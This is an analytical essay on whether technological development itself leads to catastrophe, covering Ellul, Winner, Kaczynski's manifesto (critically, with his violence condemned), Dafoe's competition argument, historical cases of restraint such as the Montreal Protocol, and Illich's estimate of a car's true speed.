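# Does Technological Development Itself Lead to Catastrophe? The Techno-Skeptic Argument and Its Critics

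## What is the argument that technology itself leads to catastrophe?

The techno-skeptic argument is that technological development itself, and not only dangerous machines or the misuse of good tools, makes catastrophic social harm likely. Techno-skeptics think that ordinary development by well-meaning people with sensible reasons leaves societies with systems they cannot control and can no longer live without. The idea goes back at least to 1863. Its opponents, the technology optimists, hold that continued development lowers the total risk and harm people face, or can be made to.

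Critics often call techno-skeptics Luddites, which gets the Luddites wrong. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed knitting frames and power looms between 1811 and 1817. NPR's *Get with the times*, a history of the word from June 2026, traces their grievance to factory owners who used the wider, faster machines to cut wages, lower quality and bring in unskilled labour. The workers first published letters in the Nottingham newspapers asking their employers to stop. They had no unions and no vote, and when the letters failed they began breaking the machines. The state sent in the army and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The journalist Brian Merchant told NPR that the workers hated "the way the machinery was being used", not "the machinery itself". A decent settlement on pay and prices would presumably have satisfied most of them.

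A settlement of that kind would not satisfy a techno-skeptic, who objects to the direction of technological development as a whole, whoever owns the machines. The political theorist Sean Fleming, in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), distinguishes this position from similar ones by asking what would make a person drop the objection. Radical environmentalists might accept modern technology if they believed it could solve climate change and save the remaining wilderness. Fleming's subject, Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, would not have. He granted that a rational plan might one day solve the environmental problems, but he still wanted the industrial system gone. Most techno-skeptics are less absolute than he was, and almost none are violent.

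### The five claims

The argument has many authors, and they stress different parts of it. Put together, it comes to this:

1. No one steers technological development. Inventors, firms and governments each make choices, but the sum of their choices follows pressures that none of them controls.
2. Adopted technologies become hard to decline. Other people, institutions and equipment adapt to a technology until abandoning it costs too much, a state that economists call lock-in.
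3. Reliance erodes the abilities people would need without the technology. This is deskilling: a person or a profession loses an ability because a machine now exercises it.
4. Connected systems fail on a growing scale. Under tight coupling, meaning a connection between parts so close that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene, one breakdown causes the next in a cascade.
5. Competition and growing destructive power make a disaster likely. Rivals cannot afford to hold back, and the things they build become more dangerous.

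An optimist can attack each of these claims separately, but refuting some would weaken the argument more than refuting others. If communities can decline technologies, it matters much less that nobody steers technological development as a whole, because each community can choose for itself. If people keep the skills to live without a system, they can get through its failure. The claim about competition is largely independent of the others, since a war fought with engineered diseases could kill enormous numbers of people who had never lost a skill or depended on a power grid.

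### Two bad endings

Kaczynski begins his 1995 manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, by arguing that if the industrial system breaks down, the consequences will be "very painful", and worse the larger the system has grown. He infers that if it is going to break down, it had better do so soon. If the system survives, he argues, it might eventually reduce physical and psychological suffering to a low level, but only by turning people into "engineered products and mere cogs in the social machine", and no reform could restore their dignity and autonomy.

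Kaczynski wrote that continued development will "certainly" bring more indignity and more damage to nature, and "probably" more social disruption and psychological suffering. He said only that physical suffering "may" increase in rich countries, and he conceded that industry had greatly lengthened lives there. He was thus surest about the harms that need not kill anyone. He claimed that the outcome would be bad whether the industrial system survived or collapsed, but he did not predict that it would collapse.

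This makes the argument hard to refute but also a little ambiguous. If an optimist shows that food supplies and power grids have become steadily more reliable, the techno-skeptic can reply that a system that never fails is the other ending. But "catastrophe" then means mass death in one ending and, in the other, a comfortable life that many of the people living it might like. Whether that second life is a catastrophe depends on how much self-direction is worth compared with comfort and long life, and accident records can't settle that question.

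The conclusion also has a strong version, that catastrophe is near certain if development continues, and a weak version, that development adds to the risk. Optimists can agree that particular technologies add particular risks, so they dispute the weak version only when it means that development as a whole adds more risk than it removes.

The two versions of the argument are linked by the way risk accumulates over time. If development carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through $n$ years is $0.999^n$, which is about 90 per cent over a century, 37 per cent over a thousand years and practically nothing over ten thousand. A small yearly risk that never falls therefore leads to the strong conclusion over a long enough period. A falling risk may not, because if people halved the yearly figure every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever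 would be about 82 per cent. Much of the disagreement between strong techno-skeptics and optimists is about whether the yearly risk stays constant or falls, and a list of past disasters is weak evidence on that unless it shows a trend.

### Autonomy, determinism and existential catastrophe

Writers in this field use "autonomy" in two senses. Human autonomy is people's ability to decide matters that shape their own lives and to act on those decisions, and Kaczynski thought the system destroys it. Autonomous technology is the thesis that technology develops under pressures no person or institution controls. Techno-skeptics tend to believe that people lose their autonomy because technology is autonomous, so both senses can appear in a single sentence.

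Technological determinism is the view that technology largely shapes society, rather than the reverse. Bazela (2026), in *From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay on Catholic teaching, adds to the definition that society must therefore accept technological systems as they are, but this does not follow. Determinism concerns what technology does to a society and leaves open who or what directs the technology. If a government chose every new technology with great care because it knew that each one would remake the country, determinism would be true there even though technology was under firm control.

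An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A breakdown that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Kaczynski's other ending might be one even if nobody died, provided that the loss of autonomy was permanent and that autonomy was most of what made the human future worth having.

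### From Butler to Kingsnorth

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius", that became known as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, treating the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive ancestors. He predicted that their descendants would enslave their makers. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this, but Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler used the idea again in his satire *Erewhon* (1872).

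Forster (1909) supplied the theme of dependence in *The Machine Stops*. His characters live alone in small underground rooms where a worldwide Machine meets every need. HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) describes them as "utterly helpless" when the Machine begins to fail. Forster combined both bad endings in one plot, in which people first give up their independence and then the Machine breaks down.

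The American historian Lewis Mumford argued that the most powerful machine is an organisation whose parts are human beings. He discussed Butler's letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), as Rekveld mentions in *darwin among the machines*. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul extended the argument from machines to what he called technique, all the methods that people choose for efficiency in every field. Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, argued that once tools grow beyond a certain scale, people can no longer choose to do without them. The political theorist Langdon Winner treated autonomous technology as a political question, and Kaczynski argued for revolution. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that self-replicating technologies would enable very small groups to cause mass destruction. The English novelist and former environmental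 campaigner Paul Kingsnorth is a present-day proponent of the view. His *Against the Machine* (2025) treats technology, money and state power as one force that uproots people from place, tradition and faith.

The Catholic Church now accepts several of the techno-skeptics' premises but rejects their conclusion. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on AI, warns that human control over AI may diminish as systems learn more independently, that people may come to rely on it too much when making decisions, and that current approaches to AI can deskill workers. It also criticises the "technocratic paradigm", which treats every problem as solvable by technology alone. But it holds that AI, like any technology, can do good if people direct it well.

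Pope Leo XIV went further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching), which he presented on 25 May 2026. He wrote that regulating AI is not enough and that the world must "disarm" it, by which he meant freeing it from the mentality of armed competition in commerce as well as in war. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he added that "Disarming does not mean renouncing technology". At the launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said that people must be free "to use these technologies or not", a freedom that techno-skeptics think lock-in has largely abolished. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also said there that AI development takes place within incentives and constraints, including commercial concerns and geopolitical pressure, that can conflict with doing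 the right thing. His remark is a mild form of the claim that no one steers technological development.

Leo differs from the techno-skeptics in holding that people still have a choice. Those who accept the strong conclusion think that the people building the technology cannot stop. Leo framed the matter as a decision between rebuilding the Tower of Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem, and Bazela reads the whole encyclical as a warning against determinism.

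### Kaczynski and his sources

Kaczynski studied at Harvard and taught mathematics at Berkeley before he withdrew to a cabin in Lincoln, Montana. For 17 years he planted or mailed bombs, and his targets included scientists and corporate executives. The Nation's *What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber* calls the search for him the FBI's most expensive manhunt to that date. In 1995 he threatened to intensify the killings unless *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* printed his 35,000-word manifesto. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that the FBI recommended printing it in the hope that a reader would identify the author. His family recognised his style of argument, and his brother turned him in, according to BackStory's *The Terror of Technology*. He died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide.

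None of the five claims excuses any of this. Scholars study the text partly because other violent people read it. Fleming reports that it has been translated into more than a dozen languages and has admirers ranging from anarchists to neo-fascists. According to the British magazine UnHerd, a Mexican group that took up Kaczynski's cause began sending bombs to scientists in 2011. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) notes that the gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo quoted him.

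They also read it because it is a real argument. Kaczynski's lawyers maintained that his beliefs about technology came from mental illness, and a defence psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. Fleming finds good evidence of depression and anxiety but little of psychosis or delusion. The prosecutors called the ideology a cover for hatred, and had a 1971 journal entry in which Kaczynski gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". But in the same entry he directed that revenge at "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment", which he accused of threatening freedom. Fleming concludes that the motive was both personal and political, which fits the entry better than the prosecutors' reading does.

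Little of the theory was Kaczynski's own. Fleming worked from copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin, along with decades of prison letters, so he could check what Kaczynski had read and when. The critique of technology comes mainly from Ellul. The manifesto's psychology is based on the "power process", a supposed human need to set goals, work for them and reach at least some of them. According to the theory, industry has made survival easy, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as hobbies and sport, which do not satisfy the need. Fleming traces both ideas to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. The concept of "oversocialization", or drilling social norms into people to excess, appears to come from the biologist René Dubos. Kaczynski took almost nothing from the environmental movement except the phrase "wild nature",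 and he had not heard of the radical group Earth First! until about 1987, nearly a decade into the bombings.

Kaczynski's argument depends on its borrowed psychology more than it may seem to. If people can live contentedly without struggling for food and shelter, the ending in which the system survives looks far less terrible, and his dilemma loses one of its two bad outcomes. The ideas he borrowed from Ellul have to be judged on Ellul's own reasoning. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) reports the writer Stephen Hayward's judgement that Kaczynski's views on technology were "neither original nor wholly ill-founded". Hayward also notes that Kaczynski and Ellul corresponded, and that Ellul, whom Yad Vashem honoured for helping to save French Jews during the Holocaust, never became an anti-technology radical.

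## Does technology develop outside anyone's control?

In 1954, Jacques Ellul published *La Technique*, the book from which Kaczynski took most of his account of technology. It drew little attention in France and found most of its readers in the United States after an English translation, *The Technological Society*, came out in 1964. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul accepted that people often control individual techniques, such as operating machines, building roads and printing newspapers. But he thought that the whole body of efficient methods had outgrown human control.

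### Ellul's account of technique

Ellul took machines as the model for technique, but he also applied the word to bookkeeping, advertising and military drill. He reserved it for methods that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". A practice becomes technique when specialists write down what people used to do by habit, measure the results and replace the habit with whichever method scores best. The New Atlantis gives the example of standardised testing in American schools. Once the tests are in place, everyone concentrates on raising scores and stops asking what schooling is for.

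Ellul thought it obvious that technique is rational and artificial, so he based his argument on its less familiar features. One was what he called automatism: once people can measure how well each method works, they adopt the most effective one without really choosing. He gave the example of a surgical operation that was once impossible. When it becomes feasible, surgeons start performing it without anyone deliberating about whether they should. Ellul concluded that a human being in this position is only "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques".

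Self-augmentation is the tendency of techniques to multiply by building on one another. The internal combustion engine led to the car and the submarine, and the car led to traffic engineering. Thousands of people make small improvements, and no single one of them matters much.

Ellul used "monism" to mean that all techniques share one character, so people cannot keep the good uses and discard the bad. For example, he argued that the methods police use to catch murderers work best when the police keep records on everybody, and that a dictator can use the same records.

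New techniques also force the development of others. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, and the power loom absorbed the surplus. *Ellul and Technique* describes techniques as a system in which any change to one element alters the whole and any change to the whole alters its elements.

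Universalism is the spread of technique to every country and every part of life. Nineteenth-century industry drew workers out of European families and villages whose ties were already weakening. When firms later exported factory work, they reproduced this instability abroad.

The last feature is autonomy, the claim that technique follows its own laws while politics, economics and morality adjust to it. Ellul's clearest example is the adoption of automation by industry and the armed forces. He argued that the technical possibility came first and that people found the reasons afterwards, even though the decision looks economic or political.

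Most of this is good description, but I think automatism fails, and much of the rest depends on it. A method is only efficient relative to some measure. The operation with the fewest deaths may not be the cheapest or the one with the quickest recovery, so somebody has to decide whether survival, cost or recovery time matters most. Another problem is the breadth of the concept of technique, which Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, raised at a 1962 conference in California that discussed Ellul's ideas. If technique includes every rational method, a law that bans a machine is also a technique, and it becomes hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

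### Drift and reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) made two narrower claims that are easier to test. One, which he called technological drift, is that many technologies, each developed for a narrow purpose, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, leaving societies with changes that nobody chose.

His best case is the snowmobile among the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the district in the 1960s for fishing trips. Herders saw that they could use snowmobiles to do the annual round-up in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals. The reindeer went wild, and the herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Families that could not pay for the machines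 and their upkeep sold their stock, some herders became wage labourers, and a highly egalitarian society quickly became unequal.

The Skolts chose the snowmobile for a sensible reason, but they neither chose nor foresaw its other effects. Winner thought this was a problem for the standard theory of democracy, in which people organise to defend their interests, because people cannot organise against an effect they do not yet know about. By the time they know, they can often only ask for compensation.

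Winner admitted that actions have always had unintended consequences. Drift happens because people don't know what effects a technology will have, and sometimes they can learn. Another community of herders could have looked at what happened to the Skolts and limited the number of machines. Drift shows that people often fail to control the effects of technology the first time, which is a weaker claim than that they can't control them.

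Winner also claimed that people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, an official at the organisation behind the American college entrance tests said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it. The tests were originally a way to measure education, but they now helped shape what schools taught.

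Winner found the same thing on a larger scale in big organisations and the industries around them. They buy up their suppliers or tie them to long contracts, so that the market no longer constrains them. They come to dominate the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. They use advertising to create demand for what they already make, and they announce threats or shortages that only their own expansion can fix. When they finish one job, they look for another. After NASA put men on the moon, for example, it proposed a space shuttle, missions to Mars and Venus, and space colonies. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the aerospace "team" must not be broken up.

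He often wrote as if such a system had wishes of its own, though he said he meant large groupings with people acting and thinking inside them. People's own interests are enough to explain the search for a new mission. Engineers want to keep their jobs, contractors want orders, and members of Congress want employment in their districts.

A project can evidently fail even when it is technically possible and has an organised lobby behind it. Winner listed the American supersonic airliner and the anti-ballistic missile programme as examples of reverse adaptation, but Congress had stopped funding the airliner in 1971, and the army shut down its only anti-missile site in 1976, months after it became fully operational. Both projects had the support of powerful contractors and thousands of workers. Britain and France did build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but their airlines retired it in 2003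 without a replacement.

### How competition could do the steering

Organisational self-interest explains why particular projects outlive their purpose, but not why so many societies, with different rulers and religions, have all moved towards more powerful technology. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation that he called military-economic adaptationism, which does not require technology to be an agent.

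The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt and how they reorganise to use them, and they compete through war and trade. Those that adopt effective technologies tend to grow richer and stronger, while the others lose territory, fall under foreign influence or copy their rivals to avoid either. After enough rounds of competition, most surviving societies use the effective technologies, even if no one wanted that outcome. Rulers don't need to understand the process, although those who do will probably copy sooner.

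Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had proposed something similar to repair Marx's theory of history, which lacked a convincing reason why technology should keep advancing. He argued that a higher level of technology makes a culture or state more likely to survive. Kaczynski later used a selection argument of this kind to predict that technological societies would destroy themselves.

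Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* provides historical evidence for the mechanism. It examines the adoption of new technologies over two centuries and finds that states adopt faster when power is spread among more rivals. Milner and Solstad argue that leaders push adoption because they fear attack or coercion. This differs from drift. The Skolts did not see what was coming, but a government that builds railways because its neighbour has them knows what it is doing. It controls its own policy, but not the rivalry that makes every other policy look dangerous.

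Selection takes time, and it takes longer when the advantage is smaller. Suppose two countries start level and one grows a percentage point a year faster because it accepts machines that the other refuses. After ten years its economy is about 10 per cent larger, a gap its rival can easily survive. After a century it is more than two and a half times as large. A weapon that wins wars can decide the contest almost immediately. Selection therefore leaves societies a lot of choice about technologies with small or slow benefits, and very little about decisive ones. It should also be weaker where a society has no serious rivals, or where rivals can make binding agreements with one another.

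### Simultaneous invention

If competition selects technologies, it should matter little who invents them, and the history of invention supports this. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876.

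The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had collected 148 cases of multiple discovery by 1922. Robert Merton later argued that this is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining.

A list of multiples does not show how many inventions had only one inventor, so it cannot establish Merton's claim by itself. The inventors were also less independent than they look. Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, but both lived in industrial economies where generators had recently made electricity cheap and where anyone who could make aluminium cheaply stood to get rich. I think the evidence shows that inventors are usually replaceable when the prerequisites and the demand exist, so persuading one inventor to stop will seldom prevent an invention. But simultaneous discovery is not evidence about whether a society must adopt the invention.

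Some of the people most impressed by this evidence are technology enthusiasts. Kelly (2010), a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argues from simultaneous invention that if history were replayed, much the same inventions would arrive in much the same order, and he is delighted by that conclusion.

### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay its arrival at the valley floor. They argue that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on earlier ones, rather than design it. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs.

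Besides simultaneous invention, they cite civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had been separated from his own for more than 10,000 years but also had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. They infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

Barnett and colleagues then apply this to AI. A tool that assists a cleaner still needs a cleaner in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one present. They argue that machines that replace workers will therefore outcompete machines that help them, and that someone will build the replacements. Ellul could have accepted most of this reasoning, but he would have said it described servitude. The essay, which ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at the company, concludes that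 people should hurry to automate all work because doing so would bring abundance and medical cures.

Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully. The convergence is looser than they suggest. They list the wheel among the inventions that different civilisations made independently. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but did not build carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The Incas ran an empire of some ten million people without wheeled vehicles and, as far as scholars can tell, without writing. Societies with similar problems often find similar solutions, but local conditions can mean that a society doesn't have the problem in the first place.

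Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he thinks the trend is towards more coordination, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. This is a hope about the future, and the trend is disputable. Cosmos Institute's rebuttal calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism" and replies that people have steered technology before, citing renewable energy as the model to copy.

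The essay also moves too quickly from what will happen to what people should do. It concedes that societies can delay a technology. Even if full automation is inevitable, whether it arrives in ten years or in fifty could make an enormous difference, since people could use the extra time to prepare for it.

### The bicycle

Sociologists who take an approach called the social construction of technology reject the idea that technology develops along a single best path. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in 1984, with the bicycle as their main case.

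The standard bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel because the pedals turned it directly, and a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked the speed and the danger. Women, who had to ride in long skirts, and older men saw a machine that threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker say there were in effect two machines, a "macho" one and an unsafe one, and that different groups therefore wanted engineers to solve different problems. They call this interpretive flexibility. One result was rival designs, including tricycles and, in 1879, a low bicycle with a chain drive to the rear wheel.

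The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop patented his in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres, until riders who used them began to win races. Racers then saw the tyre as a way to go faster, and the argument ended, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. By the late 1890s the low bicycle with equal wheels, a chain and air tyres had become the standard.

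This directly answers Ellul's automatism. Efficiency alone could not determine which bicycle won, because riders disagreed about what a bicycle was for. But the case can also support determinism, since the winning design was both safer and faster, spread round the world, and is still used for most bicycles. Studied month by month, the 1880s look like a dispute that could have gone several ways, but over the whole period since then, one design replaced the rest. Dafoe argues more generally that constructivists and determinists can both be right because they work at different scales.

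Winner objected in 1993 on different grounds, arguing that constructivists study the groups who have a say in a design but neglect those who have none, and that they show little interest in what a technology does to people after closure. For example, the Skolt families who lost their herds had no part in designing the snowmobile.

### Four cases of restraint

If technology develops outside anyone's control, we would expect few cases in which people gave up a useful technology and kept to that decision. Barnett and colleagues accept that nuclear power and human cloning look like such cases, but argue that nuclear power had cheap substitutes and that cloning would take decades or centuries to provide an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test because nothing can replace them.

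The history of nuclear weapons supports the techno-skeptic argument less than its proponents think. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many countries that could build the bomb have chosen not to, although some of them rely on the protection of an ally that has it.

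#### Heritable genome editing

Scientists could in principle edit an embryo's genes and so change all the descendants of the person born from it. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it.

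Almost every scientist able to create gene-edited children has held back for about a decade, and no rival country is known to have gained anything by going ahead. But there has been little to gain, so this restraint has not yet been tested much. Parents can already avoid most single-gene diseases by screening embryos, and any national advantage from edited children would take a generation to appear. American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

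#### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were excellent refrigerants, neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers also used them in aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. This was a clear example of drift, because the people who bought refrigerators had not chosen to thin the ozone layer.

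Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Parties have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

Some producers cheated. After 2012 atmospheric scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC and traced a large part of them to eastern China, where foam makers had been using it because it was cheap. The emissions fell sharply once the findings became public. Beyond the money saved by cheating, there was little to gain from holding out, because the treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join and paid poorer countries to switch.

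A ban on a technology can bring about the substitutes that make the ban bearable. CFCs have substitutes now, but the chemical company DuPont had shelved its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. A determinist will say that CFCs, like nuclear power, had substitutes, but it is a mistake to treat the existence of substitutes as a fact about the technology alone.

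#### Nuclear power

France and China kept building nuclear reactors, while other countries gave them up. Austria built a nuclear power station and voted in 1978 not to switch it on. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum. Germany shut its final three in April 2023, after more than two decades of argument and one policy reversal.

None of the countries that gave up nuclear power suffered anything like conquest or economic ruin, but giving it up did harm them. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out cost several billion euros a year, mostly because coal plants filled much of the gap and their pollution killed people. Such decisions can also be reversed, as Belgium's was when it repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Barnett and colleagues are right that these countries could manage without nuclear power because other fuels were available.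 Even so, these cases show that voters can refuse a working technology, in some cases for decades.

#### Firearms in Japan

Japan used to be the most famous example of a society giving up a technology. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin wrote that the Japanese adopted firearms after Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, used them on a huge scale in their civil wars, and then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. If a society had really abandoned a decisive weapon, that would be strong evidence against every version of the thesis.

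Historians no longer accept the story in that form. The Tokugawa shoguns regulated guns and restricted who could make them, but the lords kept their arsenals and samurai went on studying gunnery. David Howell has shown that farmers also owned guns in large numbers and used them to drive animals away from their crops. Japan stopped fighting large-scale wars with guns and put much less effort into improving its weapons, mainly because it had almost no wars to fight after 1638.

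The revised story strongly supports Dafoe's mechanism. With no serious rival at home or abroad, Japan could let its military technology stagnate for two centuries without apparent harm. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few years Western powers had imposed unequal treaties on Japan. British ships shelled Kagoshima in 1863. The Japanese domains rushed to buy modern rifles and artillery, and after 1868 the new government rebuilt the country around industry and a conscript army. The Western powers did gain an advantage over Japan by continuing to improve their weapons, but only once they came into contact with it.

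### Where control fails

These cases contradict Ellul's version of the thesis, in which technique tolerates no outside judgement. Governments judged CFCs harmful and phased them out, and voters sometimes rejected nuclear power, wisely or not. Winner's idea of drift still explains how technologies surprise people, but the ozone case shows that people can sometimes reverse unexpected harm if they notice it in time and can agree on what to do.

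I find the conditional version of the thesis, which follows from Dafoe, convincing. People lose control of a technology when it offers a large and quick advantage over rivals, nothing else does the same job, and the rivals cannot make an agreement that each trusts the others to keep. Most technologies do not meet all three conditions, and diplomacy can change the last one, as the Montreal Protocol did by making it costly to stay outside. But the few that do tend to be the ones that decide wars and make fortunes, so the thesis can be true of the most dangerous technologies even if it is false of most others.

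## Why can people not simply decline a new technology?

Governments have phased out CFCs, and Austrian voters refused to switch on a finished nuclear power station. An individual has much less power to refuse. Someone in a Dallas suburb can legally live without a car, but may then be unable to get to a job or a supermarket. Techno-skeptics use cases like this to argue that the freedom to decline a technology often means little, because life without it gets harder as other people adopt it.

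### How an option becomes compulsory

Kaczynski argues in paragraphs 111 to 130 of his manifesto that when people are free to accept or refuse a new technology, "it does not necessarily REMAIN optional". His main example is motor transport. In his account, a man on foot could once go where he pleased, at his own pace, without depending on machinery. The first cars took nothing away from him because nobody had to buy one, and those who did could travel faster and further. As cars multiplied, governments brought in licences, driving tests and traffic laws, and even walkers had to stop at lights meant for drivers. Cities then spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their work and shops. People without cars came to depend on public transport, which gives them even less control over their movements than driving does.

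He adds that the change is hard to undo because individuals and everything around them come to depend on the technology. He asks readers to imagine what would happen if someone eliminated computers. In his view, people give up a technology only when a more advanced one replaces it, so society can move only toward more advanced technology. He compares freedom to a man whose stronger neighbour keeps demanding his land. Each time, they compromise on half of what the neighbour asked for, until the neighbour owns all of it.

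Kaczynski shares Ellul's view that people can't keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy to pay for the equipment. He also doesn't expect voting to help, since each person has on average a one-millionth share in a decision that affects a million people.

He claims that each advance looks desirable by itself while their combined effect is bad. He says it would have been absurd to resist the telephone. But if every advance left everyone better off, the whole series would too. His claim can only be true if people overlook some of the costs when they judge each advance, either because those costs come later or because they fall on somebody else. Some of the car's costs, for example, fell on people who walked.

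### The power process

Kaczynski defines freedom as control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, such as food, shelter and defence. He considers being allowed to choose one's religion or sexual partners mere permissiveness. His definition comes from his theory of the power process, the supposed need to set goals and reach them by one's own effort. He says most people also need to direct that effort themselves. Half a dozen friends who plan and finish a project together satisfy this need, but an employee who follows rigid orders does not.

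He sorts human drives into those that people can satisfy easily, those they can satisfy only with serious effort, and those they cannot satisfy however hard they try. Only the second kind provides the power process, and he thinks industrial society leaves few natural drives of that kind. Food and shelter have become easy to get, and people can no longer make themselves secure by their own effort because their security depends on things like whether strangers run a nuclear plant properly.

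Research on well-being supports the general idea better than the details. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships, and studies in many countries have found that people who feel they have these things tend to be happier. In the Whitehall II study of British civil servants, those with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease later. Much of this evidence is correlational, so good health or a cheerful temperament could explain part of it.

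But Deci and Ryan define autonomy differently. In their theory, people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing, even if they rely on others or follow a rule they agree with. They also consider it good for well-being to do activities for their own sake, while Kaczynski counts most of those as surrogate activities, which he thinks leave most people less than fully satisfied. None of this research shows that people must struggle for food to be content. Still, no study of happiness could have changed Kaczynski's mind, because he wrote that he would oppose industrial society even if most people were well satisfied with it. He considered it demeaning to meet the need through hobbies or loyalty to an organisation.

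### Illich and the true speed of a car

Illich (1973) argued in *Energy and Equity* that motors improve social conditions up to a certain amount of energy per person, but beyond it make people less equal and less free. In transport he put the threshold at about 15 miles an hour. Above that speed, he argued, vehicles take over the roads, so people can no longer mix walking, cycling and riding as they like and are forced to become "captive consumers" of transport.

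Illich called this a radical monopoly. A company has an ordinary monopoly when customers can't buy from anyone else. A radical monopoly arises when a kind of product drives out the ways people used to meet a need for themselves. Competition doesn't prevent this, because twenty car makers can compete for customers in a city where nobody can walk to work.

He supported this with a calculation, quoted by the environmental website Resilience. The typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including time spent driving it, parking it, looking for it, and working to pay for it, its fuel, its insurance and his fines. He travelled 7,500 miles in return, which works out to about 4.7 miles an hour, a brisk walking pace.

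The calculation gives a different result with current prices. According to NerdWallet's *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?*, the American motoring organisation AAA puts the cost of a new car in 2026 at $12,863 a year if the owner drives 15,000 miles a year for five years. The calculation also uses two assumed figures, take-home pay of $30 an hour and an average driving speed of 30 miles an hour.

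- Earning the cost takes 12,863 ÷ 30, or about 429 hours.
- Driving takes 15,000 ÷ 30, or 500 hours.
- The total is 929 hours, and 15,000 ÷ 929 is about 16 miles an hour.

A driver who takes home $15 an hour gets about 11 miles an hour from the same car. Adding 100 hours a year for parking, cleaning and repairs lowers the $30 driver's speed to about 15. A cheaper car raises it. AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025), from a year earlier, puts the annual cost at $11,577, which gives the $30 driver about 17 miles an hour. Take-home pay would have to be only about $5 an hour to bring the speed below 5 miles an hour, as in Illich's estimate. Illich listed what he had counted but not the hours for each item, so it is hard to tell what explains the rest of the gap.

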